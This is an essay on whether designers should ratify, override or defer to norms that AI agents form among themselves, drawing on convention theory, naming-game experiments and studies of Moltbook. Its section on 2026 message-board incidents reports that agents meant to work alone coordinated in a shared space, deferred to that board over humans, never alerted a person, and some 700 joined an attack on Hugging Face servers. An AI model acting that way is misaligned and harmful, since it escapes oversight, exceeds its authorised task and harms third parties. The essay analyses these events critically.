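# Whether designers should ratify, override or defer to norms that AI agents develop among themselves

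## What does it mean for AI agents to have norms of their own?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards a goal, often alongside other such systems. Agents that deal with one another repeatedly can settle on shared rules that no human wrote, and people disagree about how much authority those rules have. Some hold that they have none until humans approve them. Others hold that whoever runs the agents may change the rules at will. Still others hold that the rules deserve some deference because they solve local problems well.

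In an invented case, several firms run delivery robots on the pavements of one town, and nobody has told the robots what to do when two of them reach a crossing together. In the first weeks they block each other, back up and try again. By the third month, nearly every robot waits for whichever machine arrives from its left, and deliveries run faster. One firm now wants the rule reversed because its depot is on the side of town where its robots do most of the waiting. Whether the firms should give the rule any weight, or can drop it as they would a bad default setting, depends partly on what sort of thing the rule is.

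### Regularities, conventions and norms

A regularity is a pattern in what the members of a group do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) contrasts driving on the right in the United States, which is a convention, with eating and sleeping, which everybody does but which are not conventions. The difference is that driving on the left would have worked as well, whereas sleeping has no such alternative.

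The philosopher David Lewis worked this idea out in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view. It starts from coordination problems, in which several combinations of actions would suit everyone and people have to hit on the same one. The robots face such a problem. If one robot waits for the left and the other for the right, then either both go or both wait. Score 1 for each robot when the crossing goes smoothly and 0 when it does not:

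| | Robot B waits for the left | Robot B waits for the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A waits for the left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot A waits for the right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In both matching cells, neither robot gains by switching alone, so both are Nash equilibria. Lewis also required that the members of the group have roughly the same preferences and expect one another to conform. Each must prefer that everyone conform if all but one do. There must also be a rival rule that each would have preferred everyone to follow if all but one had followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

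Common knowledge is a demanding requirement for delivery robots, and philosophers have doubted that even people need it to have a convention. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, because with similar effort they could have learned a different one that served them equally well. On this looser definition, a convention is a shared way of acting that each follows because the others do, where another way would also have worked. The left-hand rule fits this definition, although the robots' interests overlap only in part. The firm with the badly placed depot would rather have the right-hand rule, but it prefers either rule to a jam.

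A norm also involves how members of the group react. The philosophers Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, define a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". Savannah animals gather at the same watering hole in the dry season, and most people open doors with the right hand, but these patterns aren't norms because nobody minds an exception. People do mind when someone jumps a queue. The reaction to a breach can be a correction, a cold look, gossip, ostracism or violence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, and Westra and Andrews add rewards for conforming, such as praise. When a rule works so well that nobody breaks it, Westra and Andrews ask whether a breach would draw a reaction.

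Frequency is poor evidence of a norm. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) study how phrases that language models produce become standard among people. Instead of frequency, they look at whether people correct deviations, whether they expect the phrase so strongly that leaving it out calls for an explanation, and whether it has entered templates and style guides.

Conventions are often norms too. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people usually reproach or distrust someone who defies a shared expectation against everyone's interest, including their own. Margaret Gilbert replied that this doesn't have to happen, and that rational agents could keep up a convention without enforcing it at all. The robots might be like that. A robot that ignores the left-hand rule gets stuck, and perhaps the others treat it no differently afterwards. Or perhaps they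 learn to recognise robots that push through and stop giving way to them, in which case the rule is closer to a norm like queueing.

Westra and Andrews define normative regularities so broadly that the swarming of Mormon crickets qualifies, and they accept this result. The crickets march together because each one chases the cricket in front and flees the one behind, which would otherwise eat it. In *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, the computer scientists Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) raise a similar worry. They ask whether one can safely say that a norm has emerged among agents that have no concept of a norm and have merely learned which actions are rewarded.

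There is a good reason to set a low bar for what counts as a norm in AI. Anagnou and Salge (2026) point out in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that a definition built on human psychology applies only where machine and human psychology overlap, and that the overlap may be small or empty. But with a low bar, even a cricket swarm can have a norm, and nobody thinks the swarm deserves protection for that reason. Proving that AI agents have a norm therefore cannot, on its own, show that anybody ought to respect it.

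### Three tests

Anagnou and Salge turn the behavioural definition into three tests that an experimenter can run on any group of agents.

The behaviour must converge. Pick a trait, such as which side a robot waits for, and see whether its variance across the population falls.

The pattern must also collapse when agents can no longer affect what is at stake for one another. Anagnou and Salge define a stake as anything whose loss or gain changes what an agent does, so the test doesn't assume that agents have feelings. If the pattern survives without rewards and punishments, and they never sustained it, then the agents' surroundings were producing it, as with the watering hole. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding.

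Finally, repeated runs under similar conditions must settle on different rules. This requirement excludes social patterns that could go only one way. Trading firms laid a dedicated cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The pressure to be fast came from other firms, since each firm's speed hurt its rivals, but no market of that design ever settled on slower trading, because no firm could punish another for being fast. Sharecropping in India, by contrast, did settle on different rules. In survey data from more than 300 villages, nearly everyone within a village divided the crop on the same terms, while villages with similar soil and rainfall used different ones. Anagnou and Salge count the sharecroppers' terms as a norm and the speed race as "social scaffolding".

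The collapse test has an exception. For Anagnou and Salge, a pattern that outlasts its enforcement still counts as a norm if members of the same community once enforced it. For example, people wait for the green signal on an empty street long after anyone has scolded them for crossing. If the enforcement happened in another community, the pattern is not a norm but what Anagnou and Salge call an emulated regularity. Language models, for instance, often side with a majority that is plainly wrong. They probably took this habit from text by people who faced consequences for disagreeing, though the models themselves never did.

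The firms can easily check for convergence in their logs. For the collapse test, they could replay those logs in a simulation where robots pass through one another, so that pushing ahead delays nobody. If the robots stop waiting, they had been maintaining the practice themselves. This standard is lenient, because the jam itself may have been the only penalty for breaking the rule. Anagnou and Salge accept this kind of penalty. In a laboratory game where agents gained points for choosing the same name and lost them for choosing different ones, they treat the power to match or not to match as a sufficient means of reward and punishment. Gilbert's convention without enforcers would therefore usually pass as a norm.

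Suppose instead that the ghost robots keep waiting. Perhaps every firm bought the same sensor, which detects obstacles on the left sooner, in which case there was never a norm. Or perhaps the firms froze the robots' software after the third month, so the robots still do what they learned when waiting mattered. This case is like the empty street, and the rule still counts as a norm. If a firm copied the frozen software into a new fleet in another town, those robots would wait for anything coming from the left from their first morning, but by the same reasoning they would only be emulating a norm until they began to affect one another.

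For the last test, the firms would start the same robots afresh in several similar towns. If some towns end up with the left-hand rule and others with the right, the rule is a norm. If every town ends up with the left, something else is determining the choice, possibly the highway codes in the robots' training data. Group size can also affect the result. In simulations that Anagnou and Salge discuss, small groups of agents settled on different words in different runs, while groups above a certain size always settled on the same one.

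Most published studies of AI agents were not set up to run the second and third tests, so claims that agents have "developed norms" often rest on convergence alone. The distinction matters because each kind of behaviour has to be changed differently. A firm that faces a sensor effect has to replace sensors. The trading race would stop if exchanges processed orders in frequent batches instead of continuously, but appeals to restraint would do nothing. A true norm is easier to change in one respect, since another rule would also hold once enough agents followed it, but someone has to get many of them to switch at about the same time.

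### Designed and emergent norms

Research on multi-agent systems, which long predates language models, classifies norms by their origin. A designed norm comes from an authority. A programmer writes an obligation or a prohibition, and the agents either take it into account when they choose an action or cannot take the forbidden action. (Some researchers deny that the second arrangement involves norms, since an agent that cannot disobey a rule is not following it.) An emergent norm develops among the agents as they copy one another or learn from results. Emergent norms are attractive because central policing takes a lot of resources, and rules that a designer fixes in advance stop working well when circumstances change.

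Researchers in this literature usually say a norm has emerged when a set share of the population makes the same choice, so "emergent norm" often means only that agents have converged. According to Morris-Martin and colleagues, that share is most often 90 per cent, though thresholds have ranged from 35 to 100 per cent, and few researchers ask how long the agreement has to last.

The two categories also overlap, because designers set many of the conditions in which agents develop norms. They decide what agents can see of one another and what counts as success. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, knew of no software agents that set their own goals without some overall goal from their developers. In many laboratory studies the prompt states the payoffs, and Anagnou and Salge observe that the resulting norms then follow largely from them. Designers can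 also interfere more directly. In one simulation that Morris-Martin and colleagues review, planted agents that always promoted the same rule could determine which norm the population adopted, even when a different one already prevailed, provided they could reach about 30 per cent of the other agents.

Language models also learn from human text, which already carries people's judgements about what is appropriate. Liapis and Panagopoulos therefore regard training as, in effect, a statistical record of norms that humans made. An agent told to get a good deal on supplies for a company may also be inclined to help the supplier's agent, though no one assigned a score to either aim. Norms that develop among many such agents will come partly from their instructions and partly from habits that nobody chose to give them.

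A norm can reasonably be called emergent if it arises from interaction among agents and no human enacted it, even if humans influenced the conditions. By that standard, the left-hand rule is emergent even if the robots would not have settled on it without the highway codes. But if one firm had introduced a fleet that always yielded left in order to get the rule it wanted, it would be a stretch to call the rule the robots' own. Emergence comes in degrees, and many real cases will fall between these two.

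### Ratify, override or defer

Passing the three tests shows at most that a norm has de facto authority, meaning that agents treat it as a reason to act, whether or not they should. Legitimacy is the moral right to make or keep rules that bind others. Political philosophers generally hold that power can exist without legitimacy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains for states.

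A designer can ratify, override or defer to a norm that has the first and may lack the second. A designer here is whoever builds or runs a population of agents and can change its rules, and there may be several, with conflicting interests. Each response answers the question of whether the fact that agents have a norm is any reason to keep it.

To ratify a norm is to give it standing by human approval. Those who insist on ratification think a norm has no standing until humans approve it. Until the firms or the town council approve the left-hand rule, it is only something the robots do. To override a norm is to change or abolish it without treating its existence as a reason to keep it. Those who favour overriding also deny that a norm has standing of its own, but they see no need for formal approval before keeping a rule that works. To defer to a norm is to treat its existence as some reason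 to leave it in place, though other reasons can outweigh it.

People who disagree about this may still all keep the robots' left-hand rule if it works and nobody has a better one. Their disagreement matters when the alternative is only slightly better. Suppose a right-hand rule would save two seconds at each crossing, even after the firms have paid for the changeover. Someone who overrides will switch. Someone who defers might not, because a small gain may be too little to displace a rule already in force. Someone who requires ratification has a reason to weigh against the two seconds only if someone has approved the old rule, since approval is supposed to supply what philosophers call a content-independent reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains this as a reason to follow a directive because of its source, whatever the directive requires.

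If one firm reverses its robots' norm while everyone else's robots still wait for robots coming from the left, there will be collisions. Even the strongest advocate of overriding norms has to take those collisions into account, but they show only that one firm shouldn't change alone. They would not be a concern if all the firms could switch overnight, so a defender of deference must give a reason that would still apply in that case. In the town as described, no firm can switch the others' robots, so the firm with the badly placed depot needs either its rivals' agreement or a council with power over all of them.

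## What norms have AI agents been seen to develop?

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave real AI agents a problem very similar to the one facing the invented robots at the crossing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, groups of language-model agents settled on a shared name with nobody in charge. *Science Advances* published the work in 2025, and later studies of agents' norms often start from it.

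### The naming game

Groups usually had 24 agents, all running the same model. The experimenters repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five encounters and was told to collect as many points as it could. The prompt described a game with one other player and never mentioned a group. Agents therefore had a reason to match their current partner, but no reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

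Several letters were about equally popular early on, but the population then settled on one. Groups had agreed by the fifteenth round with every model except Llama 2, the least advanced of the four. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly, and groups still agreed when the list grew to 26 letters.

Some letters became the norm far more often than others, although any letter would have worked equally well. Agents' initial preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which individual agents overwhelmingly picked before they had played anyone. But when the only options were Q and M, agents with no history showed no detectable preference in any of the four models, and their groups still favoured M.

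Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias through the first few moves of a Llama 3.1 agent. The agent almost always repeats its letter after a match and switches after a failure. Neither habit favours Q or M. The bias appears after two failures in a row. An agent that tried M and then Q goes back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that tried Q and then M goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across the likely histories, this makes M the third choice about 56 per cent of the time. As agents choose M more often, more pairs match on M, and its lead grows. A developer who tested the agents singly, with no history, would not detect the bias.

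To test how firmly groups held to a settled letter, the experimenters planted agents that always played the other one. Overturning the favoured letter took more planted agents than overturning its rival. The share needed also varied by model, from 2 per cent with Llama 3, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Some Llama 3.1 groups dropped the less favoured letter with no planted agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Two rules that work equally well can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to dislodge, so a rule's persistence is weak evidence of its merit.

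Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that any of this was spontaneous. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and picked repeating the same move as the best strategy after a match. Many also predicted that everyone would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing a result from their training data.

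Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population. Every answer was one opponent. An agent that believes this should keep using the first letter that works, which in a large group would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. Agents that were replaying a known outcome also would not let a planted minority overturn it.

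The reply is convincing about which letter wins, since the agents could not have learned from a textbook that M beats Q. Barrie and Törnberg are still right that the agents already knew how to coordinate. But people also start such games with that knowledge, and Barrie and Törnberg mention evidence that economics students reach equilibrium in them more often than others do. The agents' convention of choosing M is emergent because no human made it a rule.

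The experimenters supplied the points, which is a more serious limitation. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the game shows that agents can sustain a norm when someone gives them a stake in it, but doesn't show which norms they would form from whatever stakes they already have.

Group size also affects which norm agents settle on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents have, or create one where they have none. According to Anagnou and Salge, the size above which groups always settle on the same word varied with the model and the pair of words, from two agents to around ten thousand simulated ones. The outcome depends on the group's history below that size and, in effect, on the model's training above it, although no single agent need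 show the preference.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested agents without rewards. Half the agents in a group began with option "k" and half with "z". The program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt asked them to agree. The researchers kept swapping the two labels so that a preference for one letter could not decide the result.

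In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs. Agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. One formula described nearly every model. Let *m* be an option's lead, meaning the share of agents who support it minus the share who support the other. The probability that an agent picks that option is then

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the crowd. Suppose the group splits 60 to 40, so that *m* is 0.2. With β at 0 the agent tosses a coin. With β at 1 it picks the majority's option about 60 per cent of the time, which merely mirrors the split. With β at 3.5 it does so about 80 per cent of the time, and a small lead snowballs.

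When β is below 1, a group drifts without settling. To reach unanimity within a reasonable time, a group needs a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of its size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became impossible in practice. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

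These models are all old now, and newer ones may not have the same limits. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5 mini, and found that the majority force stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 agents to 500.

When the study appeared in *Science Advances*, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quoted De Marzo's caution that the results establish only "a basic ingredient" of cooperation and leave open whether agents could do anything complicated as a team. That ingredient is conformity, which can arise without any pressure from within the group. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which models voted at a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models showed signs of conforming to gain acceptance. They sided with their peers more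 often when, for example, ballots carried names or the vote would count in a performance review. That readiness to conform may be enough for a group of models to agree unanimously on a question that has no correct answer.

Neither experiment let agents punish each other, except that they lost points together when they failed to match. Language-model agents do punish when experimenters give them the means. In one simulation that Anagnou and Salge review, agents came to punish those who failed to punish cheats. In two of ten runs, though, almost all the agents instructed to be bold and vengeful cheated and then punished anyone who punished cheating, so the group was enforcing a bad rule.

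### Moltbook

The largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened on 28 January 2026 and was meant for AI agents only. Its agents typically use OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer and wakes it at intervals to visit the site. Within days, the agents appeared to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and to be writing manifestos against humanity.

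Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied whether agents check one another's risky advice. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. About 18.4 per cent of the posts contained language that might prompt another agent to act, such as "run", "should" or "how to". Most replies were neutral, and approval was more common than caution. But posts with instructions drew a larger share of replies warning that something was unsafe or against the rules than other posts did. Very few replies to either kind of post were abusive.

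This looks more like a norm than anything in the two experiments, because agents are reacting to what another agent did. But the method is crude. A post recommending a poem would count as an instruction if it said that everyone should read it, and a reply containing "risky" would count as enforcement whatever it was about. Manik and Wang also had no way of knowing whether any agent carried out an instruction, so they did not observe a pattern of behaviour that the reactions could maintain.

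Later studies make it doubtful that the warnings maintained any norms. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to a thread they had started. Most warnings therefore probably never reached the agents they were aimed at. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were reciprocal, against 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Agents could also use the site's own form of disapproval, the downvote, but only 1,084 comments ever received one.

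Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether using Moltbook changed the agents. The average content of the site settled quickly, while individual posts stayed as varied as before. Agents did not change their writing in response to votes or to the agents they talked with, and none stayed influential for long. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". Agents cannot maintain norms socially if they do not influence one another.

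The agents did respond to the site itself. By default, an OpenClaw agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carries it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Designers therefore created much of the uniformity on Moltbook.

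Some of this behaviour is also the work of the agents' owners. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents acting on their own from those prompted by a person. An agent on a schedule posts at regular intervals, and human prompting makes those intervals irregular. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to judge, 15.3 per cent had the regular timing of an autonomous agent, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest were ambiguous. Timing is a rough guide, since an unreliable connection also produces irregular posts. But when a security breach closed Moltbook for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents back in by hand, the accounts with irregular timing returned first, as they would if people were watching over them.

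Ning Li traced six of the site's viral phenomena, including the religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but these belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and four accounts had written 32 per cent of all comments.

Even a punctual agent's behavior may depend a good deal on its owner. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Moltbook users said they chose their agents' material, direction and limits but left the individual posts to the agents. One user's agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine".

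Manik and Wang assumed that no human had written anything in their data. Without that assumption, a person may have prompted a warning on Moltbook, or an owner may have set up a cautious agent. The model may also have learned in training to warn about risky commands, and would do so anywhere. None of these is a norm that arose among the agents. Showing the same posts to the same models away from the site would help to separate the effect of training from the other explanations. If the models warned just as often there, the forum had not contributed to the warnings.

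### The message boards

Two incidents in 2026 offer better evidence, because the agents did influence one another. In both, agents that OpenAI had deployed on separate tasks began leaving messages in a shared space. The first began in May on a wiki, where agents made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves. In the second, during a cybersecurity evaluation, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the second incident. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares both incidents with how people organise themselves in disasters.

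Agents on the second board adopted names and ways of addressing messages and marking replies. They wrote "owner" to show who was in charge of a shared resource, "HOLD" and "STOP" to pause or end an operation, and "VETO" to block what another agent proposed. One agent began the names of its messages with "zz" so that they would appear at the top of the list, and the habit spread to others.

Any agent could post under any name, and one recorded that it had "accidentally impersonated" another. About nineteen agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could check that a signed message came from whoever held the key. The board accumulated several hundred signed messages, but agents did not check the signatures consistently.

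These conventions sometimes worked. At least one agent used a veto to stop another's action, but in other cases agents ignored the markers and overwrote one another's work. Simon judges that agents clearly proposed and adopted conventions, but that the record does not show how widely they complied or how they treated violators.

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) goes further, concluding that agents on the message board together produced a social order that each of them then faced as if it came from outside. Grinbaum, a philosopher, calls this process self-transcendence and calls the social order "the Board", as distinct from the message board itself. Individual agents came and went, but their projects, roles and conventions passed to successors, and later arrivals encountered these as facts about their surroundings. Similarly, a queue consists only of the people standing in it, yet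 it constrains each of them.

The best evidence for the loop is an exchange about a promise. An agent had agreed to take part in an experiment that might end its own run but would give the others useful information. It wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, then asked for a delay. Another agent told it to "please honor commit", and the first agent's reasoning ended with "We'll honor". METR also found agents that took their concerns to the board instead of to a human and treated the board as a "reasonable authority".

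On this basis Grinbaum credits the Board with de facto authority, since agents treated its prescriptions as reasons to act, but denies that this gave it any moral legitimacy. Grinbaum also does not think the Board can bear responsibility, because it has no fixed membership and no settled way of making decisions. The paper's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which fallen angels swear a joint oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum warns that people who retell the 2026 incident will want a similar founding scene and a collective villain, and may then look less closely at those who designed and deployed the agents.

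The claim that the board had authority should be treated with some caution. Some agents obeyed and others did not. Grinbaum accepts that the reasoning an agent writes down may not be what caused its action. The investigators used AI tools to sift a record too large for anyone to read, and they warn that their analysis may overstate the coordination. A few striking exchanges show that the board had authority over some agents at some moments, but not how far that authority extended.

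This system of norms served aims that nobody had authorised. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents sometimes hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely changed what they did. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did. Simon distinguishes how well a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are accurate and whether its actions stay within its authorised purpose. These agents coordinated fairly well, but they acted on a false belief about how their work would be graded and pursued a goal they had no permission to pursue. A working system of vetoes and ownership makes a group more effective at whatever it is doing, so it counts in the group's favour only if the aim is acceptable.

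### Which of these are norms?

Anagnou and Salge's tests ask whether behaviour converges, whether it depends on agents' power to affect what is at stake for one another, and whether it could have settled differently. Applied to these cases, they give mixed results:

| Case | Converges? | Depends on rewards or penalties among agents? | Could have settled differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game, smaller groups | Yes | Yes, through points | Yes, though some names win more often |
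| Naming game, groups above the threshold | Yes | Yes, through points | No |
| Two meaningless options | Yes, with more capable models | No | Yes |
| Warnings on Moltbook | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested |
| Markers on the message board | In part | Little evidence | Not tested |

Only the naming game in smaller groups passes all three, and it does so because Anagnou and Salge accept a failed match as a penalty. No agent in that game ever rebuked or avoided another. In everyday terms the winning letter is a convention. (Pricing algorithms that answer a price cut with a price war come closer to enforcement, but they are much simpler systems.)

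Agreement on "k" or "z" is also a convention, but it rests on imitation. There was no reward or penalty involved, so hiding the other agents' choices would destroy the convention only by removing information. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) questions treating convergence as evidence of a norm, because different social processes can produce similar states. These two experiments support this, since both ended in unanimity but agents had something to lose by deviating in only one of them.

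The message board is the hardest case. The reminder to "honor commit" was a real reaction to a member who was about to deviate. But the models had seen the underlying rule, that agents should keep their promises, countless times in human text, and another group of the same agents would probably have arrived at it as well. The "zz" prefix and the exact markers could more easily have been different, but there is little sign that ignoring them had consequences for anyone. Even some conventions that look like free choices may not have been. Agents that had never seen the board's scheme for mailboxes independently invented the same one, and Simon acknowledges that similar instructions or shared training could explain this. OpenAI has the full transcripts and could replay parts of the incident while preventing the agents from influencing one another, to see which conventions still appear.

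## Does agents' acceptance of a norm give anyone a moral reason to respect it?

People waiting for a crowded bus in London queue and board in order of arrival, while in Rome the quickest get on. In *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, Lovett (2025) argues that pushing ahead is wrong in London but not in Rome, because only Londoners have a norm of queueing for buses. If their norm can create a duty for a visitor who never agreed to it, perhaps a norm among AI agents can create one for the people who run them.

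### Why queue where people queue?

Two obvious reasons to queue are that it shares out the waiting fairly and that people who have waited expect their turn. These are ordinary reasons, which depend on what queueing achieves. A content-independent reason would hold whatever the norm required. As Klosko explains in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms* (2024), people who pay a 25 per cent income tax because it is the law would have had the same reason to pay 20 or 40 per cent.

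On the deflationary view, norms never provide content-independent reasons. A norm matters morally only because breaking it may endanger someone, disappoint a legitimate expectation or take advantage of other people's cooperation. Valentini (2024) points out in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* that these reasons can lapse while the norm stays in force. For example, breaking a traffic norm on an empty road endangers nobody, and a waiter who knows that a customer never tips doesn't expect a tip.

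For the firms with delivery robots, the risk of collisions therefore counts in favour of the left-hand rule, but the fact that the robots settled on it does not.

In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini thinks the deflationary view leaves something out. In one of her cases, a family at a campsite use their neighbours' barbecue while the neighbours are away for the day. They put everything back in order, and nobody finds out. This seems mildly wrong, although it leaves no one worse off. Yet a society could acceptably allow people to borrow things the owner isn't using, so the wrong must come from the norm people actually have. Valentini also describes her father-in-law, who stopped at a red light late at night in a German village with no car, person or camera in sight. She admits this case is weaker evidence, since most southern Italians would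 see nothing wrong in driving on.

The barbecue case isn't decisive either. Lovett argues that the family did harm their neighbours, because people have an interest in controlling their own things even if they never learn that someone has interfered. A deflationist could adopt this explanation, but it still depends partly on the norm, because local norms of property help determine what counts as one's own. According to *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, accounts without genuinely conventional obligations miss part of why conventions matter, and accounts that include them rely on mechanisms that don't work.

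### Respect for other people's commitments

Valentini bases her own theory, the agency-respect view, on respect for persons. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We have a duty, which other considerations can outweigh, to respect people's genuine commitments if those commitments are morally permissible.
2. If we don't respect a norm, we fail to respect the commitments of the people who support it.
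3. We therefore have a duty, which other considerations can outweigh, to respect a norm if its supporters' commitments to it are genuine and permissible.

A commitment, in this sense, is a robust intention that gives direction to a person's life, such as an intention to practise a religion or be a good parent. A plan to pick up an umbrella is too fleeting to qualify. People can make a commitment in a moment or grow into it over years. Valentini thinks respecting people means making room for the particular lives they have chosen as well as their general capacity to choose. If a colleague goes to church in the morning, for example, we should be willing to hold a meeting an hour later.

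The second premise follows from how Valentini defines a norm. A norm exists when enough people in a place robustly intend that some requirement serve as a standard of behaviour there. For example, if people stopped wanting a queue whenever they were at the back of it, they would have no norm of queueing. In the 2024 summary of her view, Valentini adds that supporters must believe in the requirement, since otherwise they would not sincerely blame those who break it.

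A visitor who jumps the queue therefore disregards something that matters to the locals, even if the visitor doesn't share their commitment to queuing. The visitor's reason to queue is content-independent, because the visitor would have had the same reason to follow any other permissible way of boarding that the locals were committed to.

Valentini limits the duty in several ways. We have no duty to respect a commitment that results from coercion or brainwashing, such as a slave's robust intention to satisfy a master's every wish. One test she suggests is whether supporters would still endorse the norm on reflection if nobody punished breaches. The commitment must also be morally permissible, which excludes commitment to a rule that keeps castes apart. And the duty lapses when compliance would burden our own agency too much. The duty is stronger the more central the norm is to its supporters'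 lives, so we have more reason not to swear in a sacred place than to join a queue.

### Do other people's commitments bind us?

Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that we have a duty to honour other people's convictions. Suppose a neighbour parades down the street every morning wearing only a flag and would like passers-by to stand briefly to attention. The commitment is sincere and harmless, and standing still for a moment takes little effort. Nieswandt sees no duty to do it, and argues that if there were any reason to, it would more plausibly be the neighbour's happiness than the neighbour's conviction. Nieswandt also asks why it should matter, on Valentini's theory, whether a conviction is part of a shared practice or held by one person.

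Lovett imagines that everyone in France becomes committed to Londoners allocating bus seats by rock-paper-scissors. Londoners would have no duty to play, not even a slight one. Valentini could reply that the French would be intruding on a matter for Londoners to decide. Similarly, she argues that a norm requiring non-Catholics to practise Catholicism would violate their freedom of conscience, so it would be impermissible and would not bind them. But Lovett sees nothing impermissible in intending that other people do something, without forcing them to. Lovett thinks that norms determine whose commitments count. For example, guests should respect a couple's wishes about what to wear to their wedding because we have a norm that lets the couple decide.

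Lovett also objects that commitments deserve less respect as exercises of agency when people have not reflected on them. In one experiment, three-year-olds watched an adult push a block across a table with a bat. When a puppet later tipped the table to move the block, the children told it off. They were already enforcing a norm they had only just seen and could hardly have reflected on. Lovett believes that adults mostly absorb norms in much the same way. Valentini replies that a commitment need not begin with deliberation, and is genuine if the person would stand by it on reflection and without the threat of sanctions.

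Valentini's limits on the duty are also hard to apply. Nieswandt describes a baker's apprentice, committed to sustainability, who refuses to serve customers who bring plastic bags. The baker could say that the lost sales cost too much, or that the apprentice may not impose her views on customers. But if the bakery has several apprentices, the baker could easily give this one other work, and respect for her agency might then require it. Nieswandt objects that the theory can support either answer. Valentini regards this openness to different moral views as "a feature, not a bug". That is a reasonable defence of a theory about where norms get their force, but it gives a designer little help in deciding whether to keep a particular norm.

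Klosko argues that the duties are also too weak. Valentini concedes that the duty to obey the law is "potentially rather weak" and no different in kind from the duty to queue. She holds that assault and theft are wrong mostly because of the acts themselves, not because they break the law. Klosko thinks that people asking whether they ought to pay tax consider what the money is for, which fits the deflationary view better. A weak duty could still matter to the firms when a rival crossing rule is only slightly better.

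### Joint commitment

Some of these difficulties arise because Valentini treats a norm as a set of personal commitments that happen to match. Margaret Gilbert instead treats a norm as a joint commitment. Members of a group form one by openly showing that they are ready to commit together, and each member then has a right to have the others conform. Valentini finds this implausible for large groups. People at a bus stop don't remember committing to anything together. And if every supporter of queueing had a right to have others queue, someone who jumped the queue would wrong people all over the country.

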